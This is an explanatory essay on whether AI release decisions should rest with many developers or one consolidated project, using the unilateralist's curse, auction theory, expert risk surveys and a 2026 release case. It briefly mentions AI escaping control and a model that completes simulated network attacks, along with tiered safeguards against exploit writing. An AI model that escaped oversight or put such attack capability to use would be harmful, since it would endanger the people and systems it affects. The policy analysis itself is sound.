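# Pooling many AI developers' risk judgments versus relying on one consolidated project's judgment

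## The decision and three ways of making it

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and each decides for itself whether its next system is safe enough to train, use or sell. A company's staff test the system, weigh the harm it might do against the good, and reach a judgment that may be wrong. Some people who study these systems think one wrong judgment could lead to a catastrophe for people who had no say in it. Several writers and official bodies have therefore proposed moving the decision from individual companies to a single project.

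Suppose five companies could each release an AI system that would speed up medical research, but that might also help someone build a biological weapon or might escape its makers' control. Four of them look at their test results and hold back. The fifth has similar evidence but judges the danger to be smaller, so it releases its system, which becomes available even though the other four held back. A vote among the five would have prevented the release. A single government laboratory might or might not have released the system, depending on what its staff believed.

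The systems people have in mind are usually at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition. Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, has published two different definitions. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans do, and more cheaply. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires only that AI match the most capable humans on economically relevant cognitive tasks, regardless of cost. The choice between them matters little for the question of who should decide, because that question comes up with any system that several developers could each build and that would affect everybody.

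"Going ahead" also includes training a model and using it internally, as well as selling it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the danger can start before a product is released. Thieves could steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a system that a company uses only internally, and a capable enough model might escape control before its training ends. In practice, then, a developer faces several decisions, but it is simpler to treat them as a single yes-or-no decision.

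Companies also judge risk by different rules. Each leading company has published a safety framework that sets out how it rates a model's dangers and what safeguards each rating requires. Hastings-Woodhouse compared how often these frameworks called for new tests as of September 2025, measured by growth in "effective compute", the computing power behind a model adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's called for them at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. xAI had named the benchmarks it would use but had not settled which scores would lead it to act. Two companies with the same concerns could therefore have tested for the same danger at different times and set different thresholds for acting on it.

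### What a judge can get wrong

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the simplest model of such a decision. It starts from V, the true value of going ahead, counting all the harms and benefits to everyone. Somebody should go ahead if V is positive, and nobody should if it is negative. The model assumes that V is the same whoever acts. This is a simplification for AI, because a careful laboratory and a careless one could release similar systems with quite different results.

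Nobody can observe V beforehand, so each developer has only its own judgment of V, called a risk estimate. Despite the name, a risk estimate counts benefits as well as dangers, so a high estimate is optimistic.

A developer that relies on its estimate can make a wrong go-ahead, proceeding when the true value is negative, or a wrong refusal, holding back when it is positive. A wrong refusal could mean that a treatment the system would have helped to find arrives years late or never. Wrong go-aheads get most of the attention in debates about AI because some of them might be impossible to undo. But an arrangement could prevent every wrong go-ahead by refusing everything, so preventing them can't be the only criterion for choosing one.

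Estimates can be wrong because of random error or bias. If a bathroom scale reads sometimes too heavy and sometimes too light, it has random error, and averaging many readings removes most of it. If its zero is set wrong and it reads two kilos light every time, it has a bias that averaging won't remove. For an AI developer, random error might come from which tests the staff happened to run or which outside expert they asked. Bias might come from wanting to sell the product or, in the other direction, from fear of taking the blame.

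Several judges may also err together. If five companies all rely on the same flawed test for knowledge of biological weapons, all five will tend to miss the same danger. The error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this on a scale from 0, where knowing one judge's error doesn't help you predict another's, to 1, where all the judges make exactly the same error. Correlation is different from bias. Unbiased judges are too high as often as too low over many decisions, but they can still all be wrong in the same direction on a single decision.

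### Who decides

Under the any-one rule, the system goes ahead as soon as one developer judges it worthwhile. This rule applies by default when several developers are able to proceed and nothing stops them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a commercial version in which one corporation may decline to develop a profitable product that it thinks harmful, but another may develop it instead. The any-one rule produces too many harmful initiatives even when every actor means well, a problem that Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse.

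Alternatively, the developers can pool their estimates and all act on the result. They might average their numbers or take a majority vote. They might also share their evidence and reasoning and try to reach a joint view, which takes more time and trust. In every version, several organisations assess the question separately before the group decides, and a developer that is outvoted has to hold back.

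A consolidated project is a single national or international organisation that is the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI in its territory. The decision rests on its own estimate of the risk. It could employ thousands of people and let them argue at length, so it may pool many judgments internally. But there is no second organisation, with its own staff and frontier systems, that has formed a separate view.

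### The proposals for a single project

In 2025 Bostrom found no publicly known frontier AGI effort run by a national government or an international organisation. Most proposals to create one borrow from an older institution.

The national form is named after the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The best-known official version is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises American lawmakers. The report's top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for government control for a different reason, to take a dangerous technology out of the hands of oligarchs. Some critics oppose the comparison with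 the bomb, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

Washington has since funded something that looks rather different. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI across 278 projects.

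A second model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund and run together. *CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes an EU-wide effort with one talent hub and one to five computing hubs, open to partnerships with like-minded non-EU countries. Private companies could build on its public research, so such a laboratory would become a consolidated project in the strict sense only if governments also stopped others from working on frontier AI.

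Forethought's 2026 proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would share votes according to investment, hire one or more companies to do the development, and ban all frontier training runs outside the project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it.

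A single project need not belong to governments. One variant in Bostrom's paper is a publicly traded "AGI Corp", with shareholders all over the world, which could buy its competitors while friendly governments held back the rest. Bostrom takes no position on whether one such company would be better than several. At least one detailed plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes the opposite approach. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

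The arguments for a single project mostly concern things other than the quality of its judgment. The American commission wanted to win a race. Forethought's 2026 note gives the main benefit of a monopoly as the ability to pause for a few months, which a project without close rivals could do, and lists worse decision-making among the possible drawbacks. Forethought's earlier paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), raises a problem that bears directly on judgment. Without competing projects, fewer people would have both the technical knowledge and the incentive to expose malpractice in the one that remained. Consolidation takes the decision away from the most optimistic company, at least within the project's territory, but it is less clear whether that usefully removes the unilateralist's curse or replaces it with a single estimate that nobody independent checks.

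### Five developers and a bad idea

Some numbers make the arrangements easier to compare. Take five developers, each able to release the same system, and let the true value of releasing it be −1, so that all five should refuse. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus an error:

estimate = V + d

The error d follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of zero, so the estimates are unbiased. To begin with, the errors are independent, so ρ is 0. Each developer cares only about the common good, takes its own estimate at face value, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues used the same assumptions for their main illustration.

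Consider one of the five alone. With V at −1, its estimate comes out above zero only if its error is greater than +1. On a bell curve about 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of the mean, which leaves 32% outside, half of them too low and half too high. Only the high ones do any damage, and they make up about 16% of the total. The exact calculation uses the cumulative distribution function F, which gives the share of errors below a given size:

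p = 1 − F(−V) = 1 − F(1) = 1 − 0.841 = 0.159

So a single competent, well-meaning developer wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time, or roughly one time in six. This rate falls to 2.3% at V = −2, where the mistake is easier to see, and rises to 30.9% at V = −0.5. The model is symmetrical, so if the true value were +1, the same developer would wrongly refuse 15.9% of the time.

Value is measured in standard deviations of a developer's error, not in lives or dollars. A true value of −1 therefore means that the net harm is as large as a fairly ordinary misjudgment. Doubling both the harm and the spread of the errors would not change the 15.9%, because that figure depends only on their ratio.

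Nobody has measured that ratio for a real AI system, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the system was in use. The 15.9% comes from assumptions that Bostrom and colleagues chose for simplicity, and a different error distribution would give a different figure, so it should not be read as an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The example can hold the developers' skill and motives fixed while changing the rule for combining their judgments.

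The rules can lead to different decisions in the same round. Suppose the five estimates are −1.9, −0.2, −1.4, +0.3 and −0.8. Four developers rightly conclude that they should refuse, though one only narrowly. The fourth developer makes an unremarkable error of +1.3 and believes that the release would do slightly more good than harm. Under the any-one rule, that developer releases the system. If the developers average their estimates, they get −0.8 and refuse, and they also refuse if they vote, by four to one. A consolidated project has only one estimate. It refuses with some confidence if its staff judge as the first developer did, but if they judge as the fourth did, it releases the system, and no other developer has an estimate to set against theirs.

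## When any one developer can go ahead

The developer that released the bad system in that example was no worse a judge than the other four. It happened to make the largest upward error, and on another occasion a different developer would have done so. A lone developer wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time, but with five developers, the bad system is released if any one of them makes that mistake.

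### From one developer to many

To find the combined chance, Bostrom and colleagues start with the chance that nobody goes wrong. Each developer wrongly goes ahead with probability p, so it rightly holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N developers hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

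P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Two developers both hold back 70.8% of the time (0.841 × 0.841), which leaves a 29.2% chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead. For four developers the chance is 49.9%, which the paper rounds up to just past 50%, and for five it is 57.8%. The unilateralist's curse in this example is the 42-percentage-point difference between five developers and one.

| Developers | Wrong go-ahead when V = −1 | Wrong refusal when V = +1 | Average error of the highest estimate |
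|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% | +0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | +1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | +1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.001% | +1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | under 0.001% | +1.87 |

The figures depend heavily on how bad the idea is. At least one of the five goes ahead 10.9% of the time when the true value is −2, and 84.2% of the time when it is −0.5. The curse can also affect very harmful systems, because −1 can represent a very great harm where the evidence is poor and errors are large.

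As the number of developers grows, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead approaches certainty. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove this in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, and give one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the idea's net harm exceeds it, no developer will misjudge the idea badly enough to proceed.

The any-one rule also has an advantage, shown in the table's third column. If the true value is +1, five developers miss the benefit only if all five err, which happens about one time in 10,000.

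Whether that advantage makes up for the extra harm depends on the mix of good and bad systems. Suppose that systems worth +1 and systems worth −1 are equally common. The average value per decision is then 0.34 with either one or two developers, because the benefit the second developer adds exactly matches the harm it adds. The average starts to fall with the third developer and is 0.21 with five, so the any-one rule does worse than a lone developer. If bad systems are more common than good ones, even the second developer makes things worse. Developers recognise more harmful systems more easily, so increasing the harm from bad systems doesn't necessarily have the same effect. If the bad systems were worth −2 and just as common as the good ones, the second developer would add about three times as much benefit as harm.

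The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied a similar problem in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), which compared organisations in which either of two fallible managers can approve a project with organisations in which both must agree. The first kind accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz suspected that the case for the first kind would grow stronger once bankruptcy had removed the firms that chose badly. That reasoning holds when a firm's mistakes mainly hurt the firm itself. They also noted that the case for requiring agreement may be stronger when one organisation's decisions affect others.

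### Why good intentions don't prevent it

Every developer in the model cares only about the common good, so selfishness does not contribute to the 57.8%. A selfish company can cause further harmful releases, either because its interest differs from the public's or because it misjudges its own interest.

The curse also does not depend on optimism, although an optimistic bias would raise the chance of a wrong go-ahead even for a lone developer. Pessimism lowers that chance, but adding developers can outweigh the benefit. If every developer's estimates were one unit too low, a group of five would wrongly release the system 10.9% of the time, less often than a lone unbiased developer, but a group of twenty would do so 36.9% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse could sometimes usefully offset too much caution, though they think such cases may be rare.

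Under the any-one rule, the highest estimate decides whether a project goes ahead, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when the typical one is accurate. A single developer's error averages zero, but the highest of five errors averages +1.16, as the last column of the table shows. When the true value is −1, the most optimistic of five developers will therefore, on average, estimate it at slightly above zero. Each extra developer adds another chance of an unusually large overestimate, and underestimates that might have balanced it have no effect on the outcome.

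### The winner's curse

Oil companies ran into the same statistical problem at auctions. When several companies bid for drilling rights worth the same to all of them, the company whose geologists give the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Companies therefore tend to win the land they have overvalued, even if the estimates are right on average. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971, and *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) made it widely known among economists.

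Some members of a group can be too optimistic even when the group is much too pessimistic on average, as in a classroom experiment that Thaler describes. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2.

Evidence from real auctions is less clear. In the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, which suggests that many winners paid far more than they needed to. A study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another study of the same sales, using different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that the companies made money, although 12 of the 18 main bidders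 would have made more by bidding less.

The two curses differ in who bears the harm. An oil company that overestimates a field loses its own money and can see the loss in its accounts, so it has reason to bid more carefully next time. A developer that overestimates the value of an AI system may profit while other people bear most of the harm.

### Raising the bar

A sensible bidder bids less than its estimate of an item's value, because it might win only by having overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar adjustment for decisions about the common good, and it doesn't require developers to talk to one another.

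A developer's decision about whether to release a system matters only if all the others hold back, because otherwise the system will be released anyway. So it should decide as if it were the most optimistic of the group, and several equally competent developers had considered the same question and decided against release. Their restraint is evidence that it has overlooked something, and it should go ahead only if its own evidence is strong enough to outweigh that.

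The size of the adjustment depends on what the developers believed before they looked at the evidence. In the paper's example, their starting belief about the true value follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have the same spread. A lone developer should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. Each of two developers should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require an estimate above 1. In mathematical terms, the best threshold T is the one that maximises the average of

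V × [1 − F(T − V)^N]

over all the values that V might take. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N developers goes ahead.

This works well if everyone does it. With a threshold of 1, four developers facing a true value of −1 wrongly go ahead 8.8% of the time, down from 49.9%. However, they wrongly refuse a system worth +1 in 6.3% of cases, up from 0.06%. Both figures are below a lone developer's 15.9% rate for each kind of mistake, because the higher threshold lets the four make use of their separate sets of evidence even if they never speak to one another. They also have no reason to abandon the arrangement. According to the 2013 paper, Armstrong (2012) showed in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that when identical actors share a goal, none of them can do better by switching to a different rule while the others keep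 to the best common one.

The LessWrong forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* reaches a less encouraging result in a simpler model, in which a developer has only a favourable or unfavourable impression and can't tell how strong the evidence is. If everyone acted on a favourable impression, a rational developer would infer from the others' inaction that they all had unfavourable ones, and would hold back too. But if everyone reasoned this way, inaction would reveal nothing, and the developer might as well trust its own impression. Rational developers in this model therefore act on a favourable impression only some of the time.

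In the post's example, 15 perfectly rational altruists each have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each should act on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formula, at least one of them still goes ahead with a harmful project about 43% of the time. That is much better than the 99% that would result if they all followed their impressions, but it is still a poor result, and far worse than a majority vote would achieve.

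### What a developer would have to know

To set the right threshold, a developer has to know how many others could release a similar system, how large their errors tend to be and whether those errors are independent. It also has to know what range of true values to expect before seeing any evidence, and whether the others are raising their thresholds too. In the paper's example, every developer knows all of this. Bostrom and colleagues say that the full calculation might typically be infeasible for people.

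Even the number of developers can be hard to find out, since a company may not know what its rivals or a foreign government are training in secret. Oil companies may have had the same difficulty. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) describes a study of American offshore leases in which companies lost money on average when seven or more of them bid. The study's preferred explanation was that most leases attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies had allowed for fewer rivals than they faced in those auctions.

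Overestimating the number of rivals also does harm, because it makes a developer too cautious. A developer with no rivals that believes it has three, and so uses a threshold of 1, will refuse half of all systems worth +1. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) describes a similar problem in auctions, where fear of overpaying can stop companies from bidding and so prevent worthwhile sales. Shared errors would also make the developers' thresholds too high, because the other developers' restraint would then be weaker evidence against going ahead.

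A developer that raises its threshold depends on the others to do the same. If three of the four use a threshold of 1 and the fourth still goes ahead on any estimate above zero, the chance of a wrong go-ahead is 21.5%, up from 8.8% when all four use 1. The three would have trouble finding out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. The developers also treat one another as competitors, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes, so the three cautious ones may lose business to the fourth.

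Developers might not make the adjustment even if they had all the facts, since experiments on bidding suggest that many people wouldn't. In Michigan Public's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025), Thaler advises that "the more bidders there are, the more cautiously you need to bid", but people in laboratory auctions tend to do the opposite. In one set of experiments by Kagel and Dan Levin, bidders with some experience made an average profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and lost an average of $0.54 per auction, while fully rational bidders would have made $4.82.

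Practice doesn't reliably fix this. Thaler describes a problem in which students bid for a company whose owner knows its true value and will sell only if the bid is at least that high. Because the owner accepts mainly when the company is worth little, any bid loses money on average, so the right answer is not to bid. Sixty-nine business students played 20 rounds for real money and saw the result after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. In a separate auction experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid against rivals for a living, did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their trade but did not carry over to a new setting.

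AI developers are in a worse position than those students. They may face only a few of the most dangerous decisions, and they get little feedback when they wrongly hold back a system, because nobody sees what it would have done. It seems unrealistic to rely on each developer to work out the right threshold alone. Sharing evidence or taking a vote would remove much of the guesswork, if the developers could agree to do it.

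### Has acting alone done more harm than good?

Many people we now admire acted against the judgment of their peers. If scientists and dissidents had always held back when most of their colleagues disagreed, we might have lost much progress. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues on these grounds that the curse has benefited society overall and that pressure to conform is the greater danger.

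Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection themselves. They concede that it is not at all clear their advice would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it throughout history. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo, who on a simple reading of the advice should have stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun when the Catholic Church told him to. Bostrom and colleagues call this implication embarrassing.

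Other cases turned out badly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had one or two dozen wild rabbits brought to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Plenty of other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Some cases are hard to judge. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first told no one. When war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

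A list of successes can't show whether the any-one rule did more good than harm, because the model predicts successes too. Under that rule almost every good idea goes ahead, including many that most people would have rejected. We would also need to count the harmful initiatives, and nobody has a complete list of successes or harmful initiatives. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better, perhaps because they were fewer but more spectacular.

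They also consider why acting alone might have been good for humanity overall, if it was. People in the past may have been far too deferential, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2013 version adds that the good results may have been luck. Scientific advances may have been less like many separate bets than like one large bet on the benefits of knowledge, and a single bet can pay off even if it was unwise.

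These two explanations lead to different advice. If past generations were lucky, we should correct for the curse now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, correcting for it helps only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it has faded in science, where prizes now go to people who do something first. The leading AI companies also compete to be first, so excessive deference to one another is probably not their main failing. Their employees may still find it hard to speak up, though.

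Ellsberg's case suggests another reply, that the people able to act may be the wrong group to consult. The officials who had access to the papers would probably have voted against the leak, but the public might have voted for it. The same point can count against releasing a system, since two out of three companies might favour a release when most of the people it would affect would not.

### Where other safeguards already exist

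Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it matters in most of life, because societies already have institutions that catch this kind of mistake. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Many competing researchers are looking for such molecules, so the curse would seem to call for caution. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, since later stages of drug development exist largely to find dangers. Withholding it would lose a possible treatment and add little safety. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

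The argument depends on someone else being able to stop a bad idea before it does serious damage. Armstrong says this is less likely when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. He gives future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

Extreme disasters are so rare that experts have little data and must rely on theoretical models, which may give very different answers. Wider disagreement makes the curse stronger. If the true harm stays the same but the spread of the developers' errors doubles, the chance that at least one of five wrongly goes ahead rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged this work, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods that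 developed for ordinary laboratory risks.

Armstrong also distinguishes between large and small companies. If a small company's product is harmful, regulators can often restrict it before it spreads far. A large technology company can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and if the product is popular, governments may find it hard to take away. He therefore thinks the largest companies have the most reason to distrust their first estimate.

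## Whether AI release decisions follow the most optimistic developer

The any-one rule does the most harm when developers disagree widely about a system's risks and the most optimistic estimate determines whether it is released. People who work on AI certainly disagree about its dangers. It is harder to show that release decisions follow the most optimistic developer, because a company may also go ahead with a system that its own staff think is too dangerous.

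### How far the estimates differ

Companies don't publish estimates of V. People do publish estimates of one part of it, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but usually for AI in general rather than a single system. These estimates roughly show how much informed people disagree, but they aren't the numbers the model needs.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The answers depended partly on the question's wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the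 wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025.

If five of these researchers, picked at random, each ran a company, the most optimistic one's estimate of the danger would probably be well below the group's average. There is about a 97% chance that at least one of the five would put the danger at 5% or less. Over many such draws, the five answers would average about 16%.

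Forecasts also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median estimate of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Two developers who agreed about everything except the speed of progress could therefore have risk estimates that differ by a factor of five or more.

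The same panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 70%, and the general public said 35%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 if business continued as usual. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates are closer to the panel's forecasts than they sound.

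The people who run the leading companies are not obviously at the optimistic end. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk of xAI has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

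Some researchers give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At the other extreme, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). They were answering somewhat different questions, so the gap between their answers overstates how much they disagree on any one question.

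Amodei's 25% estimate of the chance of disaster is five times the median researcher's, yet Anthropic continues to build AI. This need not be inconsistent, since someone might accept that risk for a 75% chance of something wonderful, or might think other companies will build the technology anyway. In either case, the company's reason for continuing is not that its chief executive thinks the danger is small.

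AI systems give much more uniform answers than people do. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. A developer that asked several models for a second opinion might therefore find agreement but little independent evidence.

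### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, one developer held back a model and another soon released one of similar ability. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) reported that day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, that the company thought the software industry needed time to prepare because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

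By 24 April, 17 days later, OpenAI had released its own new model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI said in *GPT-5.5* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, that the release had the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then ran both models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. Ten runs are too few to show that either model was better, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

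On those facts, the any-one rule seems to describe events well. Anthropic delayed its own model because it decided the world wasn't ready for that level of hacking ability, but it could not delay OpenAI, which put a model with roughly the same ability on general release within three weeks.

But OpenAI also limited access to the kind of capability Anthropic held back. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for a known flaw, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* (2026). Approved users on a middle tier can get the code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is no more capable but refuses less, will run the attack against a test server. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure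 were getting this version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that safeguards still block even trusted users from activity such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

Both companies kept the most dangerous uses from the public, Anthropic by limiting who could use the model and OpenAI mainly by limiting what the public version would do. OpenAI may have released a public version because it was more optimistic about the danger, had more confidence in its safeguards, or wanted to keep up with a rival. Only the first reason would make this a case of the unilateralist's curse, and only if the release did more harm than good, which nobody has shown.

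Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement on 9 June, when it released two versions of a single model, according to the unofficial site mythos.one (2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general release and passed high-risk requests, such as those on hacking or biology, to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, which did not reroute them, stayed restricted. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that three days later the US government suspended access to both for all foreign nationals.

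Anthropic may have waited nine weeks simply because its safeguards took that long. The timing also fits the view that OpenAI's release forced Anthropic to follow, but the safeguards explanation is simpler. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes an April statement in which Anthropic had already said that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview but eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". The delay still gave Project Glasswing's partners some time to fix flaws, though less than they would have had if no one else had released a comparable model.

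### How one release can lead to another

Under some safety frameworks, one company's decision to release a system can lead another to lower its safety requirements. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the terms may have changed since.

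The reasoning behind such a clause is fairly sensible. If anyone can already buy a tool for attacking power stations, a second seller adds less danger than the first did, so a company that kept every safeguard would lose customers without making the world much safer.

When several companies reason this way, one release can lead to others. In the earlier example, the five developers' estimates were −1.9, −0.2, −1.4, +0.3 and −0.8. The developer at +0.3 releases its system first. Suppose that each release makes the remaining developers rate their own release 0.5 higher, because more of the harm will now happen whatever they do. The developer at −0.2 moves to +0.3 and releases. With two systems out, the adjustment is 1, so the developer at −0.8 moves to +0.2 and releases. The adjustment then rises to 1.5, which moves the developer at −1.4 to +0.1, and after that release it rises to 2, which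 moves the developer at −1.9 to +0.1. All five systems are released, although four of the developers were initially opposed and none of them learned anything new about the danger.

The 0.5 adjustment is invented, and a smaller one would stop the chain early. But the example shows how a clause of this kind makes the any-one rule worse, because the most optimistic developer's decision about its own system also changes what the other four are willing to do. OpenAI's fourth condition would slow the process, because each developer that followed would need a system somewhat safer than the one it was responding to. The condition would also make a company's minimum standard depend on what its least careful rival does.

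If a rival's system has been in use for six months and nobody has misused it, that is evidence about V, and a cautious developer should take it into account. But the clause applies when a rival's release makes the world more dangerous, so the developer relaxes its rules without any reason to think its first estimate was wrong.

### Going ahead against one's own estimate

In the unilateralist's curse, a developer goes ahead because it wrongly believes the release will do more good than harm, whereas a developer in a race may go ahead even if it expects more harm than good. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes industry leaders who acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful.

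Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out how this could be rational. Two players are racing to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize, R. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players suffer damage D, whoever deployed it. Building it costs I. The expected payoffs are:

going first: πR − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Going first is better whenever πR is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

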